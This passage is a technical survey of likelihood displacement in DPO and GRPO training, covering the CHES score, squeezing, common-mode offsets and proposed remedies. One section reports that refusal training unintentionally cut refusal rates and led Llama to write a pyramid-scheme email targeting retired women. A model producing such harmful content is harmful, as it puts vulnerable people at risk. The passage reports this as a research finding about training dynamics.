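Plain DPO was unreliable on this kind of data. Across six models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, its effect on the F1 score for the main labels in PV-Miner ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 3.4 points relative to supervised fine-tuning. F1 penalises both missed and spurious labels. TAB-PO adds a likelihood term for chosen tokens whose probability is below a threshold, including those whose DPO gradients cancel. It raised the F1 score by 1.3 to 6.6 points.

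That term also covers uncertain tokens after the first difference, so the improvement is not evidence about cancellation alone. Missing signal also seems unlikely to be the only problem, because restoring part of it did worse in one case than restoring none. Lowering the threshold from 0.87 to 0.25, which restricts the term to the least certain tokens, reduced the score of Llama 3.2 3B from 80.5 to 61.6, while plain DPO, without the term, scored 74.8 on the same model. Applying the term only to tokens before the first difference would directly measure how much cancellation lowers performance.

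## Similar internal representations and the fall of the preferred response

Lowering the probability of a dispreferred response can also lower that of the preferred one, even when the two share few words, because a model may represent different wordings in similar ways. Razin and colleagues traced this effect, called likelihood displacement, to such similarity in settings ranging from one-word answers to safety training.

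### Training on one word

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on one prompt at a time with one-word responses, which rules out interference from other pairs or later tokens. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After fine-tuning each model with supervision on one-word answers, they trained it on a randomly chosen prompt for 100 steps. They repeated this for ten prompts per combination of model and response words, and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose.

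| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in the chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |
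| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The harm from a fall in the preferred response's probability depends on which responses gain that probability. A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless because the meaning stays the same, but a shift from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer. The harmful cases in the table all come from preference pairs whose two responses have similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never".

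The table measures each fall from a high point in a run to a later low point, not from the start of training to the end. In the Llama runs where "Yes" was preferred to "No", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.53 on average in the first five steps, so it must have started at 0.47 or lower. By step 100, two lower-case spellings had gained a combined 0.95, and the probability of "Yes" had fallen almost to zero.

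The harmful shifts were often temporary. When OLMo trained on "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 within five steps, but by step 25 the probability of lower-case "no" had risen by 0.90. With "Sure" preferred over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" ended 0.86 higher than it started. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can pass through a harmful state than that it ends in one. This is still a concern because ordinary DPO uses each pair only a few times and could stop while the model is in that state.

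Displacement also occurred in models without prior supervised fine-tuning. Under IPO, the probability of "No" in OLMo fell from 0.88 to 0.01, but the probability of "Yes" in Llama fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. Razin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for IPO, so these figures do not show which loss is safer.

### When the hidden state can move

These results don't contradict the theorem that a one-token pair always separates as intended, because the theorem assumes that training changes only the output layer and leaves the hidden state h fixed. In a real model, training also changes the lower layers, which changes h.

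Let W_v be the output layer's vector for token v, so that the token's score is W_v · h. Razin and colleagues add the effect of a moving hidden state by treating h itself as a trainable parameter. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to h is W_v − W̄, where W̄ is the average output vector, weighted by the model's probabilities. In the DPO step W̄ cancels, so h moves along W_w − W_l, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The chosen token's log-probability then changes by

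C [ (1 − p_w + p_l) |h|² + (W_w − W̄) · (W_w − W_l) ],

where p_w and p_l are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. The part with |h|² is the result for a fixed hidden state and is never negative. The other part comes from the moving hidden state and can be. It includes −W_w · W_l, so similar output vectors push the chosen token's probability down.

Training can make a word with the opposite meaning more likely, as a small example shows. Let the first entry of each output vector represent negation, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (2, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). If h is (0, 0.29), their probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Training on "No" over "Never" moves h along (1, 0) − (2, 0) = (−1, 0), which is away from negation. In units of C, the log-probability of "No" changes by −0.42, "Never" by −1.58 and "Yes" by +1.5. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but the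 probability they both lose goes to "Yes".

Real output vectors have a similar geometry. In Gemma 2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and a perpendicular component of length 3.14. Moving h along this difference therefore does little to favour "No" directly and can favour words with unrelated meanings.

An earlier hypothesis attributed displacement to the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely response shifts probability to the outputs that are already most likely. The analysis behind it used a fixed hidden state. Razin and colleagues prove that, in that setting, the upward push on the chosen token always offsets the squeezing effect, so squeezing alone cannot explain the fall in the preferred response's probability.

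Their model is still a simplification. A real hidden state is computed with weights shared across all prompts, so training cannot move it freely, and a change made for one prompt affects others.

Training on other prompts can lower the chosen word's probability even when their preference pairs do not contradict it. Suppose "Yes" is the chosen word for one prompt, and "Sure" is chosen over "Maybe" for another. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.2 and "Maybe" 0.05 on the first prompt, training on the second prompt's pair tends to raise the probability of "Sure" on the first prompt and lower that of "Yes". For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the two prompts' hidden states have a positive inner product and the model already favours the other pair's chosen word over its rejected one.

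### The CHES score

Longer responses have a hidden state at every position. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen response's tokens, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|²

The inner product H_w · H_l measures how much the two responses' representations overlap, and |H_w|² is the overlap of the chosen response with itself. The score is zero for two identical responses and positive when the rejected response overlaps with the chosen one more than the chosen one overlaps with itself. A high score predicts that the chosen response will become less likely.

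The CHES score is a simplified form of |g_w|² − g_w · g_l, which determines how a DPO step changes the chosen log-probability. For the output layer, setting every product of prediction errors in that expression to 1 gives |H_w|² − H_w · H_l, the negative of the CHES score. The score is therefore positive when the cosine between H_w and H_l exceeds |H_w|/|H_l|, which is the condition ρ > 1/R with summed hidden states in place of gradients.

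Setting the error products to 1 is crude. In Razin and colleagues' measurements, just over 69% of the products were positive on average, so the score gives roughly three in ten the wrong sign. It also gives tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, whose gradients are tiny, the same weight as uncertain ones.

The score also omits the terms that involve output vectors, and those terms explain the one-word experiments. Two one-word responses to the same prompt have the same hidden state, so H_w equals H_l and the CHES score is exactly zero for every such pair, whether the preference is for "Yes" over "No" or for "No" over "Never".

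Response length strongly affects the score. Because the hidden states of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, each additional rejected token tends to raise the score. If all hidden states were the same unit vector, the score would be n_w(n_l − n_w), where n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. One of the ten highest-scoring pairs for Llama has a 210-token chosen answer to an arithmetic problem and a 425-token rejected one, for which this formula gives 45,150. One of the ten lowest-scoring pairs has a 508-token chosen recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token rejected reply with no recipe, for which the formula gives −249,936.

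A length-normalised version replaces each sum with an average over the response's tokens. If all hidden states were identical, this version would be zero regardless of the responses' lengths.

### How well the score ranks pairs

Razin and colleagues tested CHES with the same five-subset experiment they used for edit distance. They drew the pairs from 5,000 random UltraFeedback pairs and from the 9,691 human comparisons in AlpacaFarm, another dataset of instructions and answers. Scoring the pairs requires only one forward pass through the data and no gradients.

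On UltraFeedback, the subsets' order by score matched their order by displacement in every model plotted. Chosen responses became much less likely after training on high-scoring pairs and more likely after training on low-scoring ones. The probability of five subsets falling into the predicted order by chance is 1 in 120. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, including with IPO. Neither edit distance nor the inner product of the two responses' final hidden states predicted displacement.

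However, these tests did not normalise the score for length or compare it with length alone. Low-scoring subsets tend to contain long chosen responses, which have more tokens whose log-probabilities can rise, so part of the ranking may reflect the difference in length. This effect may be real, since a longer rejected response often has a larger gradient, which makes the chosen response's log-probability more likely to fall. But a developer can count tokens without running a model. Repeating the tests on pairs of responses of equal length would show how much the hidden states add.

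The ranking is also based on averages over 512 pairs, so it is stronger evidence that CHES can find the risky part of a dataset than that it can predict the outcome for a particular pair.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

To see whether displacement can cause harm in more realistic training, Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of the 435 unsafe prompts the team took from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. The team used about 370 of these prompts for training and the rest for testing.

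Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another.

After one pass through the data, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The log-probabilities of the chosen responses fell by an average of 59 for Gemma and 48 for Llama. One prompt asked for an email promoting a pyramid scheme to retired women. Llama had originally written two refusals to this prompt, but after DPO it wrote the email.

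None of the training data rewarded compliance over refusal, and the training had no competing goal such as helpfulness. As with training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", the likely explanation is that the preferred and dispreferred refusals have similar representations, so reducing the probability of the dispreferred one also reduces that of the preferred one, and the lost probability shifts to compliant responses.

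A follow-up by Razin and colleagues complicates this explanation. They trained each model only on pairs with two refusals and, separately, only on pairs with two non-refusals, and refusal rates fell by similar amounts in both cases. Displacement explains the result with two refusals. In the pairs with two non-refusals, however, the responses that lost probability were compliant, which does not by itself explain why the models refused less.

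### Removing pairs or rewarding likelihood

Razin and colleagues compared two remedies. One adds a likelihood term on the chosen response to the DPO loss. The other keeps the original loss but trains only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The researchers also trained on a separate dataset in which humans had labelled the chosen response as a refusal and the rejected one as a non-refusal.

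| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the likelihood term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering raised refusal rates the most even though the chosen responses still became less likely, so it must have worked by changing which responses gained probability. The lowest-scoring pairs tended to have one refusal and one non-refusal, so the update pushed against compliance. A specific refusal could become less likely while refusals as a group became more likely. The likelihood term, by contrast, protected each chosen refusal but kept the many pairs that made another refusal less likely.

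Razin and colleagues chose the likelihood term's weight to maximise the refusal rate, so the comparison was fair to it in that respect. But filtering also shortened training. Five per cent of 370 pairs is about 18, which is less than one batch of 32, so one pass is a single update, compared with about 12 on the full dataset. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, although it cannot by itself explain why they increased. Training on a random 5% of pairs would separate the effect of the score from that of the smaller dataset.

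It is also unclear whether filtering by CHES worked better than filtering by the existing labels would have, because keeping only pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal would probably select many of the same examples. The score would be more useful for data without these labels, such as general instruction data, but Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves answers there. In their refusal experiments, refusal rates fell again when they kept more than 15% of the pairs.

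DPO has improved many models, so they do not argue that displacement is usually harmful. They expect more harm in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct, so probability that leaves a correct answer usually goes to a wrong one.

### Later work on displacement

Displacement remains an active research problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and looks for conditions on the training objective that would prevent it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical problem for preference methods and repeats the finding that CHES filtering can work better than a likelihood term.

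Other papers extend the idea to models that process images or video. *ACPO* (2026) attributes the fall in the chosen response's probability in vision-language models to the tokens it shares with the rejected response, and multiplies the rejected gradient by a coefficient between 0 and 1. *LeanPO* (2025) argues that displacement is worse in video models because successive frames repeat much of the same information. This is plausible if the repetition makes the hidden states of different responses more alike, which one could check by computing CHES scores with and without the repeated frames.

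*LeanPO* also lists three explanations from earlier theory: limited model capacity, interference between training examples and a poor starting point after supervised fine-tuning. The one-word experiments show that displacement requires none of these, since it occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one example without prior fine-tuning. Each could still make displacement worse.

### Correct answers that barely gain

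The interaction between chosen and rejected responses also occurs in GRPO, between the correct and wrong answers in a group. Deng and colleagues call it lazy likelihood displacement when the probability of a correct answer falls, or rises only slightly, whereas the definition of displacement used for DPO includes only a fall.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO's weights depend on p, the share of answers that are correct. Each correct answer gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p), and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). If two of eight answers are correct, the weights are 1.73 and −0.58. If six are correct, the weights are 0.58 and −1.73, so the push against each wrong answer is three times as strong as the push towards each correct one.

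Deng and colleagues built a group version of CHES that applies these weights and, unlike the original score, keeps the prediction-error products. They then tested whether the questions with the highest scores were also those whose correct answers gained least from a single update. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 57 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, five of the ten highest-scoring questions were also among the ten that gained least, an overlap of 50% against 17.5% expected by chance. For Qwen-Math-1.5B on 47 questions from the MATH dataset, the overlap was 60%, against 21.3% by chance.

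This test is finer than the one with 512 pairs per subset because it measures one step on one question. The overlap is far from complete, even though the score contains much of the first-order expression for that step.

The same algebra can score individual tokens. For each token in a wrong answer, Deng and colleagues multiply its hidden-state similarity to each token of the correct answers by the corresponding error similarity, then sum the products. A high total means that lowering the token's probability is likely to lower the probability of the correct answers too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* explains that the method adjusts only the tokens of wrong answers because tokens in correct answers, though they can contribute to the same problem, also help to make those answers more probable.

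Their method, NTHR (negative token hidden reward), reduces the penalty on wrong-answer tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. This threshold is a multiple of the lowest average influence that any one correct answer has on the group. One example question is how many odd numbers there are among the primes below 30. A wrong answer lists the primes correctly but later omits 29 and arrives at 8 instead of 9. Its high-scoring tokens include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the correct part of the reasoning.

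In the single-update test, removing the penalty on high-scoring tokens increased the gain of correct answers for every question in all three models. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only a little. This is good evidence that the score identifies the tokens responsible.

The evidence for better final models is weaker. NTHR raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks in all five comparisons with GRPO:

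| Model | GRPO | NTHR | Change on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.72 | 12.66 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26.96 | 28.48 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.14 | 41.94 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 37.80 | 39.60 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.88 | 36.30 | −1.0 |

Much of the improvement comes from small benchmarks. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points on that benchmark, so one more correct answer accounts for most of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's gain in its first comparison. The 3B model gained mainly because its score on AMC, another competition set, rose 12.5 points, while its scores on MATH500 and Olympiad fell.

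### Collapse in search agents

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a more severe form of displacement in models that use a search engine. The model writes a query, reads the results, searches again if necessary and then answers. GRPO training on this task often collapses, with the reward dropping to zero.

In the run described in most detail, the likelihood of correct responses barely changed at first, even though the reward was rising. Between about steps 60 and 120 it fell slowly while the reward continued to improve, so a developer watching only the reward would have had little warning of the collapse that followed. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and training collapsed.

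One cause is that wrong answers often begin with a good search. By step 140, about 60% of the first queries in wrong answers retrieved the same documents as a query from a correct answer. GRPO penalises these queries along with the rest of each wrong answer.

In GRPO, how far this lowers a good query's probability depends on how many correct and wrong answers contain it. Suppose six of eight answers are correct. A query that appears in one correct and one wrong answer gets a combined weight of 0.58 − 1.73 = −1.15, so the update pushes its probability down. If it appeared in all six correct answers and one wrong answer, the combined weight would be 3.46 − 1.73 = +1.73, and the update would push its probability up. In DPO, the gradients from the two copies of a shared beginning cancel exactly.

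Search results add to the problem because they contain text the model did not write and would not have predicted. The model then assigns lower probabilities to the tokens it writes next, which makes their prediction errors and gradients larger. The gradients of correct responses also grow as those responses lose probability, and later updates can do more damage. In tests of single updates at different stages of training, the share of questions whose correct responses became less likely rose to more than half between steps 120 and 140.

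When an update makes a query or answer less likely, the proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty on the tokens whose likelihood fell. It applies to responses whose reward is at least the group's average. GRPO alone collapsed within 300 steps in all four models tested, while the runs with LLDS remained stable. In one model, a penalty weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while a weight of 0.2 prevented it.

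Average exact-match accuracy across seven question-answering benchmarks also rose, from 35.0% to 48.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 39.6% to 48.3% for its instruction-tuned version. The GRPO figures are published results from the best checkpoint before collapse, so the gain combines the direct effect of LLDS with the benefit of the longer training it allows.

Preventing the fall in likelihood prevented the collapse, which supports the view that displacement is part of the cause. This is not conclusive, because LLDS also limits how far the model can move in each update, which could stabilise training whatever caused the collapse. Other researchers attribute such collapses to differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. Comparing LLDS with a penalty that limits rises and falls equally would help distinguish these explanations.

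## How the relation changes during training

Both gradients change as training updates the model's parameters, so a pair of responses can start inside the disentanglement band and later leave it, even if the loss always weights the two gradients equally. Several papers describe this change as the rejected response's gradient gradually coming to dominate the update, but some of them measure a quantity that does not affect the parameters.

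### Gradient imbalance

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, and Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses. If π_w and π_l stand for these probabilities, the derivatives are

∂L/∂π_w = −βσ(−βm)/π_w and ∂L/∂π_l = βσ(−βm)/π_l

The derivative for the rejected response is larger than that for the chosen response by a factor of π_w/π_l. *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chosen response with probability 0.10 and a rejected one with probability 0.02, where the factor is five. The factor grows as training separates the two probabilities, and Ma and colleagues consider this imbalance the root cause of DPO's weaknesses.

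But training adjusts the model's parameters. By the chain rule, the parameter gradient multiplies each derivative by the gradient of the corresponding probability, which is π_w g_w for the chosen response and π_l g_l for the rejected one. The probabilities cancel, leaving −βσ(−βm)(g_w − g_l). The relevant derivatives for parameter updates are therefore those with respect to the log-probabilities, which have the same size, βσ(−βm). Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO is balanced in log-probabilities "by construction".

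The factor π_w/π_l has little to do with the strength of the update, as whole responses show. If the chosen response has a log-probability of −200 and the rejected one −220, the factor is about 485 million. If DPO pushed that much harder against the rejected response, it would never teach the model anything about the chosen one.

Yan and colleagues also show that, when β is below 1, the derivative with respect to the rejected probability π_l goes to infinity as π_l approaches zero. They conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected responses. However, the gradient with respect to the parameters is proportional to βσ(−βm), which goes to zero in the same limit if the chosen probability stays fixed.

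The DPO loss, like a reward model's loss, has derivatives of equal magnitude with respect to the scores of the two responses, where the score in DPO is β times a log-probability ratio. Both papers contrast DPO with reward models because they differentiate the reward model's loss with respect to scores and the DPO loss with respect to probabilities.

The norms of g_w and g_l affect the update, and they can become unequal. A token's gradient grows with its prediction error, whose absolute entries add up to 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. Probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02 differ by a factor of five, but the corresponding sums, 1.80 and 1.96, differ by a factor of only 1.09.

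The difference is larger for tokens that start out likely. Suppose typical tokens in both responses start with probability 0.5, and training moves the chosen ones to 0.6 and the rejected ones to 0.2. The sum then falls from 1.0 to 0.8 for the chosen tokens and rises from 1.0 to 1.6 for the rejected ones. If the gradient norms change in proportion, R rises from 1 to 2, and the probability of the chosen response then falls whenever the similarity between the gradients is above 0.5. The rejected gradient can therefore come to outweigh the chosen one, but this source of growth is limited because the sum for a token never exceeds 2.

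### The three D's

The three D's in *3D-Properties* are a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, degradation into response suppression, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses. The first and third are observations that do not depend on the analysis of the derivatives.

Yan and colleagues reproduced these effects in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference pairs. The chosen responses became more likely at first and then less likely, while the probability of the unseen responses rose. The effect was mild when the chosen and rejected responses both started at a probability of 0.12.

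They then trained two Baichuan2 language models on mathematics problems, using responses from different sources. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the table gives the percentage that received full marks, averaged over two test sets.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | No DPO training | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
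| Dataset solution | Model's own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Model's own | From Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset solution | From Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Pairs generated by the model itself worked best, and the log-probability of their rejected responses also fell most slowly. The other results are harder to interpret. For the larger model, pairs from outside sources came second, but the sources differ in quality and style as well as in the probability the model assigns to their responses.

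The same paper proposes Flex-DPO as a remedy, which gives the rejected response a smaller β than the chosen one, much as DPO-Shift does. With the chosen β at 0.1, scores on a poem-writing task no longer improved reliably once the rejected β went below 0.08.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a better explanation of why unlikely rejected responses cause problems. The explanation starts from the softmax, the function that turns the model's scores for all tokens into probabilities that sum to one.

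Suppose a step lowers the log-probability of one token y, and only the output layer changes. The score of y falls by s(1 − p_y), and the score of every other token v rises by s × p_v, where s is the step size times the squared length of the hidden state. Among the other tokens, the most likely ones therefore gain the most. The table shows the effect on four tokens with s = 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
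|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| After a step against D | 0.890 | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| After a step against A | 0.743 | 0.198 | 0.047 | 0.011 |

The step against D raises A's probability by 0.09, even though D's probability was only 0.01 before the step. Most of the gain comes from B and C, which the step did not target. A step against A instead spreads the probability that A loses over all the others.

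When a small step pushes down a token y, another token v gains probability only if p_v + p_y is larger than the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.66 here. B therefore loses probability when the step is against D (0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16) but gains when it is against A (0.15 + 0.80 = 0.95). The threshold is higher when the distribution is peaked, and it is harder to reach when y is unlikely. Ren and Sutherland prove that y always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains.

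Squeezing does not require the chosen and rejected responses to be similar, whereas entanglement is a relation between two particular gradients. Squeezing can occur without a chosen response, since lowering the probability of one unlikely token is enough to cause it. It can also lower the probability of a chosen response that shares no words with the rejected one, because the chosen response's tokens are not the model's most probable tokens.

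The equations for a single update still cover this case. If B is the chosen token and D the rejected one, their gradients have a cosine of 0.34, because raising the probability of either token lowers that of A. Squeezing can thus give the gradients of unrelated responses a positive inner product, and it also predicts where the lost probability goes.

In that example DPO would still raise B, as Razin and colleagues proved. Ren and Sutherland accept this but argue that squeezing becomes the dominant effect when the two responses' contexts are dissimilar. Two separate answers have different contexts at every position after the first difference. Even then, squeezing affects the chosen response's positions only to the extent that their hidden states overlap with those of the rejected response.

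### Where the probability went

Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the likelihood of many responses besides the trained pair, including rephrasings by ChatGPT, answers to other questions and random English sentences. Almost all of these became less likely during DPO.

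They then summed the log-probabilities of the token the model currently ranked first at each position of the chosen response, to find where the missing probability had gone. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO. During SFT, the log-probability of the chosen response itself had risen only from −130 to −90.

This shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated, as squeezing predicts. Because the measure uses whichever token is most likely each time it is computed, it does not establish that the tokens that were most likely before training were the ones that gained probability. Tracking those original tokens through training would show whether they were.

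Tracked responses lost probability faster when DPO followed ten epochs of SFT than when it followed one. This also fits the theory, because more SFT on chosen responses makes the distribution more peaked and leaves the rejected responses less likely at the start of DPO.

DPO's weighting does little to prevent this. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which extends the analysis to models that also process images, finds squeezing when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one the model already gives a low probability. The loss is small in this case, but the gradient lowering the rejected response's probability remains too large. With β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 10 still has more than half its initial weight, although the rejected response has become about 22,000 times less likely relative to the chosen one.

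If unlikely rejected responses are the problem, one solution is to make them more likely before DPO. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both responses in each pair, then DPO as usual. Before DPO, their Qwen1.5-1.8B model won slightly under half of its comparisons with the model trained the usual way. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

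The remedy may work for some other reason, such as the additional text in SFT. *Gradient-Gated DPO* tested it on Pythia-410M, and the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 12.2, compared with 11.9 with ordinary SFT. But the log-probability of unrelated responses fell less, by 20.3 instead of 27.6.

### The two halves of the update over one run

Squeezing describes single steps, whereas *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (2025) examines what each half of the DPO update contributes over a whole run. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback after SFT and had the finished model answer a separate set of questions. At checkpoints from every 1,000 steps, they computed the gradient of the log-probability of those answers and took its inner product with the chosen and rejected parts of the update separately. A positive value means that part was moving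 the model towards the answers it would eventually give.

The whole update had a positive value throughout, but its parts changed roles:

| Stage of training | Chosen part | Rejected part |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about step 3,500 | Towards the final answers | Away from them |
| About 3,500 to 5,500 | Towards | Towards |
| After about 5,500 | Away | Towards |

Wang and colleagues checked whether the rejected gradient grew while the chosen one shrank, and found that the two stayed of the same order of magnitude throughout training. Their directions relative to the final answers did change. To explain this, they hypothesise that the chosen responses help at first but later lead to overfitting, while the push against rejected responses increasingly moves probability to whatever else the model finds likely. The second part of this hypothesis is based on the squeezing effect.

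The signs are also weak evidence about how g_w and g_l relate. The rejected part of the update points along −g_l, so when it leads away from the final answers, g_l points towards them. On average, both gradients pointed towards the final answers early in the run and away from them late in the run. Only in the middle stage did one point towards them and the other away. This pattern is expected if the gradients have positive similarity, but a single direction out of billions cannot establish that, and an average over the dataset may not hold for individual pairs.

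Wang and colleagues tried removing whichever part of the gradient led away from the final answers. They removed the rejected part for the first 3,000 steps in one run and the chosen part after step 6,000 in another. These changes made the model's answers worse or its training unstable. A part that leads away from the final answers can still improve the result, because those answers are only where one particular run ended up.

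A gentler schedule that emphasises the chosen part early and the rejected part later improved on plain DPO in some settings. In two of the three settings plotted, performance dropped markedly late in training, when the rejected part dominated.

### An offset that moves both responses

The model's hidden states can also drift, more slowly, while the margin looks healthy. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) compared the last hidden state of a trained model with that of the model it started from, position by position, and averaged the differences over positions and prompts to get a single vector, the common-mode offset. The offsets for chosen and rejected responses were almost parallel, with cosines between 0.83 and 0.996.

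In the main experiments, models were trained to rank lists of four responses about driving, with a loss that resembles SimPO without the target margin γ. Within 504 steps, Llama-2-7B learned to put the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but its ability to write text collapsed. On rejected responses, 89% of the probability removed from other tokens went to one obscure token, "textt", and nearly every sampled answer repeated it. Fourteen of 17 base models eventually collapsed in a similar way.

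The loss does little to prevent this, because it depends only on the difference between responses. In four of the runs that collapsed, Li and colleagues added the offset alone to the starting model. This lowered the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 on average.

They also showed that the offset causes the collapse. Adding it to an untrained copy of the model made the copy repeat the same token, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. In the collapsed Llama-2 model, subtracting half of the offset's contribution to the token scores cut degenerate answers from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

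Squeezing favours tokens that are already the most probable, so it would not have raised this one. The tokens that took over typically started 17 to 39 units of log-probability below the model's preferred ones. The offset raises them because it adds the same amount to a token's score at every position, and that amount is largest for tokens whose output vectors are long and point in the same direction as the offset. A token can take over once this gain exceeds the lead of the token the model originally preferred. Across 510 snapshots of training, no token took over most positions while the typical gain was below that lead.

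How far the offset grows depends on when the gradient of the loss becomes small. The gradient of a logistic loss falls by about 99% from its initial value once the expression inside the logistic function reaches 5. The gap per token at which this happens is 5/0.12 = 42 for the ranking loss with β = 0.12, and (5 + 1)/2.5 = 2.4 for SimPO with β = 2.5 and γ = 1. For DPO with β = 0.1, it is only 5/(0.1 × 182) = 0.3 at an average length of 182 tokens, because DPO sums over the response.

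The table compares runs on UltraFeedback. The last column is the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

| Loss and starting model | Amount of training | Length of offset | Gain divided by lead | Degenerate answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 84 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 65 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
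| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | 3× | 85 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 1× | 33 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3× | 77 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 14 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 3× | 44 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

DPO at its usual setting stays far from collapse, even with three times the training. Adding a reference model to the ranking loss did not prevent its collapse, so DPO's reference model does not explain the difference between the two. Like DPO, SimPO after SFT did not collapse, but its answers got worse as the offset grew. Most settings have a single random seed, so small differences between rows are weak evidence.

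Li and colleagues control the offset by subtracting it from the hidden states when computing the rejected side of the loss, which removes the incentive to lower rejected scores by enlarging the offset. They also penalise the offset's length or its effect on the token scores. In four base models, no single token dominated any longer, and the models still ranked 94% to 96% of unseen pairs correctly.

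Keeping the chosen response likely did not stop most of the displaced probability from collecting on one rare token. With three times as much training on Llama-2, the token's share was 71% with a likelihood term and 81% with DPOP. The practical damage was smaller, with 2% of sampled answers degenerating under the likelihood term and 24% under DPOP.

### Weights that adapt as training goes on

Balanced-DPO, AdaDPO and Gate-DPO give the chosen gradient relatively more weight as the pair separates, without changing the hidden states. They calculate the ratio of the loss weights from the responses' probabilities, which the model has already produced, and do not compute g_w or g_l.

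| Method | Ratio d_w/d_l | When it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced-DPO | log π_l / log π_w | The rejected response becomes less likely relative to the chosen one |
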